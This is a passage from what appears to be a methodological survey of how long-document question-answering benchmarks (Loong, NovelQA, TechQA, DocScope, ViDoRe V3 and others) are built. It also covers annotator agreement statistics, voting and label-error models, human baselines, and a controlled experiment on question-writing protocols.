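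Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are somewhat more specific than those people ask while reading, and that every answer is a single sentence. They say they built DCQA mainly to train systems. A model trained on it found a correct sentence for 40.8% of the answerable INQUISITIVE questions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on the best existing dataset alone. This is a good argument for using DCQA as training data, but it doesn't make DCQA a good test of reading across a long text.

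A builder can also reduce the document to a table of facts and write questions from the table. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for the financial reports in Loong, a benchmark of 1,600 English and Chinese questions with about 11 documents per question. The builders chose hundreds of key attributes by hand, and GPT-4o extracted the values from each report. Fixed templates or GPT-4o then produced the questions, without anyone having to return to the reports. For court cases and research papers, the builders used existing records, such as the court website's categories and lists of citations.

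Finding which of 11 companies had the highest value on some measure takes seconds with a table, but would take days for someone reading the 11 reports. As a result, 1,350 of Loong's questions require several documents, and the builders wanted questions that a system would get wrong if it skipped any of them. The weak point is GPT-4o's extraction of the values. If it gets 99% of them right, about one in ten comparisons of 11 companies will include a wrong value, though not every wrong value changes the answer. The builders ran further accuracy checks. They couldn't use the table to ask about anything that nobody had listed as an attribute, such as how convincingly a company explains its losses.

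### Readers who know the book, and answers too long to use

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used annotators who had already read the novels, recruiting mostly students of English literature and letting them choose novels they knew well. The 89 novels average more than 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Each annotator wrote 20 to 30 questions per novel at five or six an hour, or about 11 minutes per question. Spending ten hours reading a novel first would have added 24 minutes per question for a set of 25. The whole annotation cost around $3,500.

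Annotators wrote half of the questions by filling in templates, which were designed mainly to produce questions that combine information from several places in the book. The builders chose these templates after finding that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 usually failed on information spread over several chapters. Three builders then checked every question for factual errors, unclear wording and whether it was too easy, and kept 79.4%.

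Like NarrativeQA, NovelQA has the drawback that language models have often seen popular novels discussed at length. Annotators who write questions from memory also probably ask more about striking scenes than quiet ones. The templates partly make up for this by having annotators go back to details the plot doesn't depend on.

TechQA's builders kept the work manageable by leaving questions out. Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues (2019), in *The TechQA Dataset*, took questions from IBM's technical forums where the accepted reply linked to an IBM support document. Annotators, nearly all without a technical background, looked for the passage in the document that matched the reply. Their instructions were to discard a question if:

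- the accepted reply had more than ten sentences on solving the problem;
- the answer in the document was longer than ten sentences;
- the answer consisted of separate passages, or was spread over several documents.

The builders said they limited the length of replies to reduce cognitive load, since matching a long reply to a document is tiring and can cause mistakes. Slightly more than 1,000 of the 15,918 candidate questions were kept, though many were rejected for reasons other than reply length.

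These limits made the annotators' job feasible, and the builders planned to relax them in later versions. The questions are realistic because the people who asked them had a problem to solve and hadn't taken their wording from the answer. But a support problem that takes more than ten sentences to solve is probably harder than average, so a high TechQA score is weak evidence that a system can handle difficult problems.

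### What splitting hides

Builders can also divide a long document among several annotators and give each a run of consecutive pages. Annotators then can't write questions that join pages from different groups. A 60-page document has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs of pages. If a builder cuts it into six groups of ten pages, each group contains 45 pairs, so annotators can write questions about only 270 of the pairs, or 15%. For questions that join three pages, only about 2% of the possible combinations fall within one group.

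Many of the 1,770 page pairs would never make a sensible question, and related pages are often close together. The six groups keep 54 of the 59 pairs of neighbouring pages, but they lose every link between pages at least ten apart, such as a figure in a table and the note that corrects it 40 pages later. Overlapping the groups recovers few of the missing pairs. With 11 groups that each share five pages with the next, annotators read 110 pages instead of 60 and still see only 395 pairs, or 22% of the total.

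The loss matters because systems do worse when the evidence is far apart. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 1,124 questions about documents of up to 100 pages. Accuracy fell substantially as the gaps between evidence pages widened and as the evidence formed more separate clusters. The number of evidence pages had a less consistent effect.

Yet DocScope's own questions come from one part of each document. A program picked the largest run of consecutive, information-dense pages, and a Claude model wrote questions from images of those pages. This gives the model coherent material, and 57.7% of the questions need more than one page. But those pages will usually be near each other, so DocScope probably has too few of the questions that turned out to be hardest.

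Thirteen annotators then answered the questions and marked the evidence, and they could browse the whole document. They spent 260 hours on this. The 273 documents average 24,561 tokens, or about 18,000 words, so reading each one once would have taken about 335 hours. The annotators must have skimmed or searched at least some of the documents, which is sensible but makes it easier to miss evidence.

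Feng and colleagues checked for missed evidence by taking 50 answers from each of three models and asking reviewers whether the models had used pages that the annotators should have marked but didn't. Reviewers found essential evidence missing in four of the 150 cases (2.7%), all of them answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This check finds a missing page only if a model used it, so the true rate could be higher.

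### Grouping by theme: ViDoRe V3

A builder can collect related pages from anywhere in the documents instead of keeping consecutive pages together. A document group is a set of related pages, sections or documents that one annotator handles together. The ViDoRe benchmarks, which test how well programs search PDF pages containing text, tables and charts, use this approach extensively.

Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025) built *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* because the best systems had passed 90 points out of 100 on the first version. They criticised existing benchmarks for taking queries from exact phrases in a document and for concentrating on single pages. For V2, a language model wrote most of the queries from summaries and descriptive data, without seeing the pages. People then improved the queries and removed irrelevant ones. The best system averaged about 60 points on V2.

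For the third version, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026), in *ViDoRe V3*, collected about 26,000 pages in ten collections, including bank reports, aircraft maintenance manuals and French physics lectures. They prepared the material in four steps:

1. A program extracted the text and described the images, and a Qwen model from Alibaba summarised each section.
2. A clustering program grouped similar summaries, wherever in the collection the sections came from.
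3. The Qwen model merged the summaries of two or three randomly chosen sections from the same cluster into a cross-section summary.
4. The builders selected a balanced mix of single-section and cross-section summaries, spread evenly over text, tables and images.

If a bank discusses staff costs on pages 40 and 310 of its annual report, the two sections should end up in the same cluster. An annotator who reads the merged summary can then ask how the two discussions fit together without reading the pages in between.

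The Qwen model wrote some of the queries from the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either from the summaries or while looking at actual pages. For each summary or set of pages, a person wrote one query of a prescribed type, such as a comparison or a yes/no question, and one of their own choice. People who worked from summaries could ask for things the summary didn't contain, as long as the document might contain them.

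#### Finding the pages

A blind query has no known answer, so someone has to find the relevant pages. A collection averages 2,600 pages and about 310 queries, or roughly 800,000 page-query pairs. At ten seconds each, checking every pair would take over 2,200 hours per collection and about 22,000 hours for all ten, compared with about 12,000 hours of human work for the entire project.

Another Qwen model therefore first flagged the pages that seemed relevant to each query. Loison and colleagues chose it after a test on 697 query-page combinations from V2, of which 103 were relevant. It caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 32% of those it flagged were relevant. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81% of those flagged were relevant, but it caught only 78% of the relevant ones. The builders chose to give reviewers more irrelevant pages because reviewers could not restore relevant pages they were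 never shown.

The choice matters most for questions that need several pages. If a filter finds 95% of relevant pages and its misses are independent, it finds all three pages needed for a question 86% of the time (0.95³). At 98% this rises to 94%, and at 78% it falls to 47%. But the misses may not be independent. The filter evaluates each page separately, so it's most likely to reject a page whose relevance becomes clear only after reading another one. Questions that need several pages could therefore lose more evidence than calculated here.

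The builders also dropped any query for which the filter flagged more than 30 pages. If a third of flagged pages are relevant, as in the test, this removes queries with more than about ten relevant pages. Open-ended queries fell from 30% to 25% of the set during filtering. Loison and colleagues think the filter was right to remove these queries because they were too vague. That is plausible, but some may instead have had a lot of evidence.

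#### Human review in tiers

Seventy-six annotators with a degree and professional experience in the relevant field did the main review, and 13 senior annotators checked their work. An annotator first judged whether the query was good. If it was, they rated each flagged page as fully relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant, marked the evidence, and wrote an answer. Queries that asked for a specific fact went to at least one annotator and one reviewer, and all others went to at least two annotators and one reviewer. A page counted as relevant if two annotators marked it, or if one annotator and one reviewer did.

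This puts the extra effort where people are most likely to miss something. Like other majority votes, a two-vote requirement can remove a page that only one careful reader recognized as relevant.

Annotators' answers were often incomplete, so the Qwen model that had filtered the pages combined the answers to each query into one. When checked with GPT-5.2, the combined answer matched at least one annotator's answer in 86.3% of cases. Loison and colleagues looked at a sample of the rest and usually preferred the combined answer, because it either joined two incomplete answers or corrected a mistake.

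ViDoRe V3 took nearly four hours of human work per finished query, including time spent marking evidence on the pages and working on queries that the builders later rejected. Grouping and summaries reduce how much the writers have to read, but the reviewers still have a lot to do.

#### Blind queries against queries written from the page

Loison and colleagues reported separate scores for the three sources of queries. The figures below are for ColEmbed-3B-v2, the best search program in their main comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a program scores highest when it puts all the relevant pages at the top of its first ten results.

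| Type of query | Model wrote it from a summary | Person wrote it from a summary | Person wrote it from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a specific fact | 0.568 | 0.623 | 0.743 |
| Compares things | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.743 |
| Joins several places (multi-hop) | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.688 |
| Average of all seven types | 0.521 | 0.565 | 0.726 |

The program did much better on every type of query when the writer could see the page. Loison and colleagues attribute this to writers basing their queries on what is in front of them. The large gap for multi-hop queries suggests that someone who looks at a few pages and writes a "multi-hop" query often produces an easy one. The program's low scores on model-written queries are also evidence against the worry that a model working from summaries would write easy queries.

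The result has other possible explanations. Blind queries may be vaguer. They may also have more relevant pages, and scores fell as the number of relevant pages rose. Finally, the reviewers may have missed more of the evidence for blind queries, so the program may have lost points for finding relevant pages they had overlooked.

### What grouping by theme repairs

Grouping by theme can put related pages together even when they are far apart in the document. Six thematic groups of ten pages contain 270 pairs of pages, as many as six groups of ten consecutive pages, but the paired pages are much more likely to be related. The method can't help with questions that connect different themes. If a report describes a new law in one section and falling profits in another, the two sections may share few words and end up in different groups, even though the law caused the fall.

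Requests for a specific fact were the most common type of query in ViDoRe V3, because annotators preferred to write these easier questions when they had a choice. Multi-hop queries were the hardest to produce in large numbers, and Loison and colleagues conclude that these queries need their own method.

However the documents are grouped, hiding the page from question writers reduces the wording their questions share with it, but only up to a point. On ViDoRe V3, when queries and documents were both in English, a program that only matches words scored 53.0 out of 100, while the best program that searched the extracted text scored 56.7. Specialist terms and company names probably explain much of why word matching came so close, since a question about a bank usually has to name it. Programs that searched images of the pages scored up to 66.0.

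Missed evidence is the only problem that grouping documents makes worse, because the relevant pages could be anywhere in the collection. Finding them then depends on the page filter and the reviewers.

These methods affect how many questions draw on more than one place in the text. Benchmark builders measure this in different ways, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Benchmark | What question writers worked from | Questions that draw on several places |
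|---|---|---|
| TechQA | Their own technical problem | None, because the builders dropped them |
| DCQA | The sentence that holds the answer | None, because every answer is one sentence |
| ViDoRe V3 | Summaries or pages | About 8% multi-hop and 13% comparisons, after the page filter |
| NovelQA | A novel they already knew | 35% |
| Qasper | Title and abstract | 55.5% of answerable questions with evidence in the text alone, counted by paragraph |
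| DocScope | One run of consecutive pages | 57.7%, counted by page |
| Loong | Extracted facts and existing records | 84%, counted by document |

The ViDoRe V3 figures are probably too low, since other types of query can also need several pages. Qasper and DocScope have similar shares of questions with several pieces of evidence, but the evidence for a Qasper question can be anywhere in the paper, while DocScope's question writer saw only one stretch of the document. A benchmark can therefore have many such questions and still be a poor test of connecting distant parts of a text.

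The table also can't show which method is best, because the benchmarks use different texts and their builders collected questions for different purposes. Nobody put the same documents through two of these methods, as researchers do in controlled experiments on splitting tasks. The closest to a direct comparison is between ViDoRe V3's three sources of queries, where the collections were the same but the writers saw different material.

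## What agreement between annotators can and cannot prove

Few readers can repeat the checks a benchmark's builders ran, so most rely on a published figure for inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Other measures correct for the agreement expected by chance, and their results depend heavily on how they estimate it.

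### Several figures for one set of judgments

Two validators judge whether each of 100 questions is valid.

| | Second says valid | Second says invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says valid | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First says invalid | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 questions, so raw agreement is 0.92. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have the form

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

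where Pₒ is raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

For kappa, Pₑ is how often two people would agree if each gave out labels at random in the proportions they actually used. If they call shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions valid, then

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

For AC1 with two labels, p is the average of the two shares, and

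Pₑ = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a formula for Pₑ, the agreement that AC1 expects by chance. With K labels, Pₑ is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, divided by K − 1, where p is the average share of annotations that a label receives. Pₑ never exceeds 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, so it works with any number of annotators, even when some skip items. On a rating scale, it can also count close ratings as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. For the two validators it comes to 0.29, like kappa. AC2 is the version of AC1 that gives partial credit for close ratings. The 0.76 reported for ViDoRe V3 is an AC2 value.

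### Why skewed labels cause the gap

Each validator called 94% of the questions valid, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 89 of the 100. The validators agreed on 92, which is about three more than chance out of a possible 11. If they had agreed that 46 questions were valid and 46 were invalid, chance agreement would be 0.5 under both formulas, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84.

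Kappa can fall to zero or below while raw agreement stays high. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose the common label every time. This always happens when one annotator gives every item the same label, because raw agreement then equals chance agreement.

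Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as random, although annotators guess only when they are unsure. Gwet's AC1 instead estimates the amount of guessing from the balance of the labels. The more evenly the labels are split, the higher the estimate. This estimate can be badly wrong. Two workers who each reject a random 6% of the questions without reading them would agree 88.7% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the validators in the example.

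Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), defend kappa by arguing that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all the items are alike. The example supports them, since the two validators rejected ten questions between them but agreed on only two of those. If the validators' job is to find the bad questions, 0.29 describes their agreement better than 0.91, which mostly reflects that both accept good questions.

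Statisticians haven't settled whether to use AC1 or kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao that favour AC1 for small samples with skewed labels, but also a warning from Vach and Gerke that AC1 measures something different from kappa and can't simply replace it.

### What to ask of a reported figure

The table of counts is the most useful thing a builder can publish, because readers can calculate every agreement measure from it. Without the table, they need at least the name of the measure, the raw agreement and the share of each label.

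Agreement scores are also less precise when they are based on few items. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) gives an example in which four observers label 12 items and alpha is 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.

An agreement figure also depends on when the builders calculated it and which judgment it covers. Agreement rises if they first drop the annotators who disagreed, or let annotators discuss their judgments. The figures can also differ widely within one benchmark. QuALITY's agreement is 0.71 for answers but 0.12 for how much text is needed to answer a question.

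Labels such as "substantial" add little to an agreement score. In 1977, Landis and Koch applied that label to kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80, but according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary. The cut-offs also don't carry over to AC1, as the example of the workers who read nothing shows.

### What a matching second answer buys

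Even a sound measure of agreement shows only that annotators are consistent. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, distinguishes this consistency from validity. In a multiple-choice benchmark, for example, annotators can all choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two people answer every question, each question has four options, and each person is wrong 10% of the time. The builder keeps a question only if their answers match. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, and both choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.33%. The builder therefore keeps 81.3% of the questions, and 0.33 / 81.3 = 0.4% of those have a wrong gold answer.

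Suppose instead that 5% of the questions contain a trap, and both people choose the same wrong option on all of them. Each person still gets 10% of all questions wrong, so each errs on 5.3% of the other questions, independently as before. Both people are now wrong on about 5% of all questions, compared with 1% when all their errors were independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared trap on 5% of questions |
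|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the answers match | 81.3% | 90.4% |
| Kappa, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four options | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Wrong gold answers among the questions kept | 0.4% | 5.6% |

The second answer key is about 14 times worse, but its agreement is higher. A benchmark's builder can't tell the two situations apart from agreement figures alone and needs outside evidence, such as an expert's check of a sample of questions on which everyone agreed.

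Matching also wastes questions, even when it works. In the first case, the builder discards 18.7% of the questions, and on nearly all of them one annotator had the right answer and the other made a mistake.

Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the average accuracy of a group of annotators can't exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, where the average includes each person's 100% agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For two people who agree on 92% of items, the average agreement is 96%, so their average accuracy is at most √0.96, or about 98%. The theorem gives no lower limit, since people who always agree could always be wrong.

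*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech labelled for whether the speaker has finished, reports that 99.3% of labels were right where two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% where they didn't. The estimate relies on 197 clips and one listener, who at first got three of them wrong. Agreement was clearly a sign of accuracy, but a listener who hears the same eight-second clip as the labellers may share some of their mistakes.

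### Majority voting

Adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more often than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. On a two-way choice, if three voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, it is right 94.2% of the time.

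The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, and some can mislead most people even when the average accuracy is the same. In the last column below, voters are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest, which also averages 80%.

| Voters | Right answers (%), all questions equally hard | Right answers (%), a quarter of questions misleading |
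|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.5 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 80.8 |

On the misleading questions, accuracy falls from 28% with three voters to 24% with five. Across all questions, five voters cost the builder five times as much as one and raise accuracy by less than a percentage point. A better reading of the text or a specialist would help with the misleading questions, but more annotators of the same kind would not.

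### Estimating each worker's reliability

Majority voting gives a careless worker the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each worker is without an answer key. For each worker it uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label when each possible label is the true one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sets out the steps for two annotators, which extend to any number:

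1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, or with a set of items that experts have labelled.
2. Use those labels to estimate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. For each item and each possible true label, multiply how common that label is by the probability that each worker would have answered as they did if it were true. Scale the results to add up to 1.
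4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one worker is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and valid and invalid questions are equally common. The first worker calls a question invalid and the other two call it valid. The score for "invalid" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the score for "valid" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The method therefore gives an 89% probability that the question is invalid, even though two of the three workers called it valid.

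The method assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate this assumption because they share training data. Crowd workers who paste their questions into the same chatbot would violate it too. They would agree with one another more than honest workers do, and the method would rate them as the most reliable. Questions with known answers are a partial defence, because they tie the estimates to something other than the workers' consensus.

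Dawid and Skene's model also has no term for an item's difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which gives each annotator one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD can't represent a worker who makes one kind of error much more often than another, such as accepting bad questions but rarely rejecting good ones. This limitation hardly matters for four-option questions, because "option B" means something different in each question and a confusion matrix over the letters would be of little use to a builder.

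*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which majority voting beat the Dawid–Skene method and GLAD when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators labelled each item. Few question-answering benchmarks have the budget for that many answers per question. With only three or four, it is more useful to estimate which workers are careless, provided each worker has answered enough questions to make the estimate reliable.

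### Disagreement as noise or as ambiguity

All these methods rest on the assumption that each item has one true label and that disagreement is error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each sentence pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

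If disagreement were only noise, the judgments on a sentence pair should scatter around a single peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten judgments per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that allowed several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments. For most pairs one peak was enough, but for 20% a second peak had more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

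They also tested whether people disagree because they see too little context, and found that disagreement grew with more context. The variance of the judgments rose from 0.34 when workers compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should widen a single peak in the distribution of judgments rather than create a second, and signs of a second peak increased between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

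Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that researchers should score systems on how well they predict the whole spread of human judgments. Their experiment shows that much of the disagreement would reappear with new annotators. It doesn't show that both opinions are defensible, because people who make the same mistake would also produce a second peak in the distribution of judgments.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) treats disagreement between annotators as a property of the population of readers. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sort its sources into ten categories under three headings: uncertain meaning, vague guidelines and annotators' behaviour. Disagreement caused by vague guidelines is a fault in the dataset, because the builder can fix the guidelines. Disagreement caused by annotators' behaviour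 is harder to classify as a fault. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), some annotators accept a conclusion that adds a small, plausible detail while stricter ones reject it, and both positions can be reasonable.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that the meaning of disagreement between annotators depends on the task, with causes ranging from slips and unclear instructions to differences in personal belief. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticises models of worker reliability for treating the consensus as correct, which can erase the valid answers of a minority group. It proposes a model that uses information about annotators' groups to remove noise while keeping systematic differences between the groups.

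Most question-answering benchmarks ask fairly factual questions, and when annotators disagree, the builders can reword the question, which works less well for inference tasks. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) chose multiple-choice questions partly to avoid disagreement, since an annotator only has to pick the option most likely to be right. Even so, they dropped about 5% of their questions because no answer had a majority or most annotators called the question invalid.

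They also found less agreement on harder questions, with an alpha of 0.67 for the hardest of their four datasets and 0.81 for the easiest. Agreement filters therefore remove hard questions along with unclear ones, and votes alone can't separate the two. Asking dissenters to point to their evidence would cost more, but it would show whether they had found a second reading or missed a sentence.

### Whose score is the human baseline?

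A human baseline can be the score of a typical individual or of several people's pooled answers. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about social situations in videos, five annotators each answered the same 300 questions. Their individual scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%, and 85.3% of the 1,500 answers were right. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right at least 97% of the time. People tend to miss the same questions, so the majority's actual accuracy would be lower, but it might still be higher than that of a system that scored 90% and beat each individual.

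Builders differ in whether they measure human performance with one person's answers or several people's combined. For QuALITY, they used the majority answer of three people. For Natural Questions, pooling answers raised the human score for finding passages by about 14 points. *TyDi QA* (2020) covers 11 languages, and a large pool of annotators for them would have been too expensive, so its builders scored one person's answer against two others'. They call this estimate pessimistic because a person can lose points for a correct answer that the other two didn't give.

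*Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in online comments, scores pools of one to ten annotators instead of choosing a single human baseline. Its model did better than a pool of three. "As good as three people" is a clearer claim than "better than humans", and benchmark builders with enough answers per question could make the same kind of comparison.

The human baseline should come from different people than the answer key, because otherwise their answers are scored partly against themselves. Nangia and colleagues collected ten annotators' answers to each of 500 questions per dataset. They took the gold answer from a majority vote of the question's writer and four of the annotators, and the baseline from a majority vote of the other six. The baseline scored between 92.8% and 95.9% on the four datasets.

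*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agreed more with the majority label of three people than with their individual labels, probably because voting removes some individual mistakes. It is therefore unfair to compare a model's agreement with a majority label to one person's agreement with another.

Test conditions can affect human scores as much as pooling does. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. The researchers then tested people on 960 such questions. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models scored higher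 than people in the first condition, and six did in the second. The equivalent choices for a text benchmark are how long people may read and whether they may search.

### How wrong gold answers change a score

Suppose that a system's true accuracy is a, that a share e of the gold answers is wrong, and that each question has k options. On the 1 − e of questions with a correct gold answer, the system scores whenever it is right, which contributes a(1 − e). On the rest, it scores only if it is wrong and happens to pick the same wrong option as the key. It is wrong with probability 1 − a, and its error matches the key's with probability 1/(k − 1). The expected score is therefore

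S = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (k − 1).

If each question has four options, 5% of the gold answers are wrong and a system's true accuracy is 90%, its measured score S is 0.855 + 0.0017, or 85.7%. A perfect system scores 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong gold answers, which gives 95% here. A system that scores well above 1 − e is reproducing mistakes in the answer key, perhaps because it had access to the key.

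The formula also gives an estimate of true accuracy from a score. GPT-4o scored 91.2% on QuALITY. If 3% of QuALITY's gold answers were wrong, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be about 94%. The human baseline would rise in the same way, so wrong gold answers distort comparisons less than they distort scores. Each additional point of true accuracy adds 1 − ek/(k − 1) points to the score, which is 0.93 points in the 5% example, so the gap between two systems narrows slightly and their order stays the same.

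*BigO(Bench)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Every model is graded against the same wrong gold answers, so their effect largely cancels when two models are compared. With 15% of the answers corrupted, treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty in the gaps between models' scores by two to three times.

These results depend on several assumptions:

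- Every question has exactly one right option, which excludes ambiguous questions.
- The system is as accurate on questions with wrong gold answers as on the others.
- When the system is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

A wrong option that misled the annotators may also mislead a system, so errors in the answer key can put the worse system first. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. System A is right on 95% of the correctly keyed questions and system B on 94%. On the other questions, A picks the key's wrong option 15% of the time and B picks it 60% of the time. A then scores 91.0% and B scores 92.3%, so B ranks first despite being less accurate.

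*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On the images whose labels human raters had corrected, models that ranked higher by the original labels tended to rank lower by the corrected ones. Removing the mislabelled images did not change the ranking on the whole benchmark, at least when a model could score with any of its top five guesses. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when the leading systems are only a point or two apart, because a few shared mistakes can then decide which one comes first.

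## Controlled experiments on ways to collect questions

A builder can't learn from agreement scores or human baselines what another method would have produced from the same texts and crowd, because those measures describe only the existing benchmark. For example, HeQ's writers improved after feedback, but all of them got it, so practice alone might explain some of the improvement.

If writers who take optional training go on to write harder questions, the training may have worked, or the keenest writers may have signed up. Assigning the training at random gives the trained and untrained groups similar numbers of keen and careless writers, and also balances traits the builder never thought to measure. A difference too large for chance must then come from the training or from something that came with it, such as extra pay. Researchers can also assign the texts at random, so that no method gets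 the easier passages.

### Four protocols, one crowd

Nangia and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Mechanical Turk, randomly assigning workers to one of four protocols. They knew of no earlier study that had measured how the collection method changes this sort of data. In all four protocols, a writer read a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four options. The researchers told writers to avoid the passage's wording in the options and to write wrong options that would tempt a careless reader.

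- In the baseline protocol, writers did only this.
- In the justification protocol, they also explained in one to three sentences how to reach the right answer and what made the question hard.
- In the expert protocol, writers took a tutorial with quizzes and trial questions, and the best 60% went on to three small practice rounds. After each round, three experts from the research team graded at least four questions per writer, sent feedback, and let the top 80% continue.
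- The crowd protocol was the same through the first practice round, after which the best fifth of the writers did the grading.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. For 500 of these, the researchers collected ten more answers per question. They then gave the questions to RoBERTa, which they had trained on school exam questions, and to UnifiedQA, a stronger model trained on 15 question-answering datasets. They measured difficulty by the human–model gap, which is people's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.

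| Protocol | Cost per question | RoBERTa gap, whole sample | RoBERTa gap, unanimous questions | UnifiedQA gap, whole sample | UnifiedQA gap, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Justification | $2.00 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Nangia and colleagues rely on unanimous questions, those on which every vote behind the gold answer agreed, because a question that divides people may be ambiguous. On these questions, expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between human and model accuracy for both models.

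In the whole sample, the gap between human accuracy and UnifiedQA's was slightly smaller on the expert questions than on the baseline ones, because people also found the expert questions harder (92.8% correct against 95.9%). The case for expert feedback therefore depends on the unanimity filter, which kept 58% of the expert sample and 71% of the baseline sample. RoBERTa missed about 40 of the 271 unanimous expert questions and 27 of the 340 baseline ones, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. UnifiedQA missed about 20 and 13, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Questions by the same writer also tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than these counts imply.

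Justifications did little, probably because many were empty and writers got no reward for thoughtful ones. The researchers read 100 of them and found that about 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of these were empty, such as a remark that the question needs good and deep knowledge. The trial didn't test whether justifications would help if builders paid for good ones or dropped writers who reused them.

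Crowd feedback cost the most and helped much less than expert feedback. The promoted workers agreed poorly when they graded questions (an alpha of 0.33, against 0.65 for the experts), so both their advice and the selection between rounds were noisy. The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 models. By this estimate, the crowd protocol's questions became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, the only step where experts did the grading.

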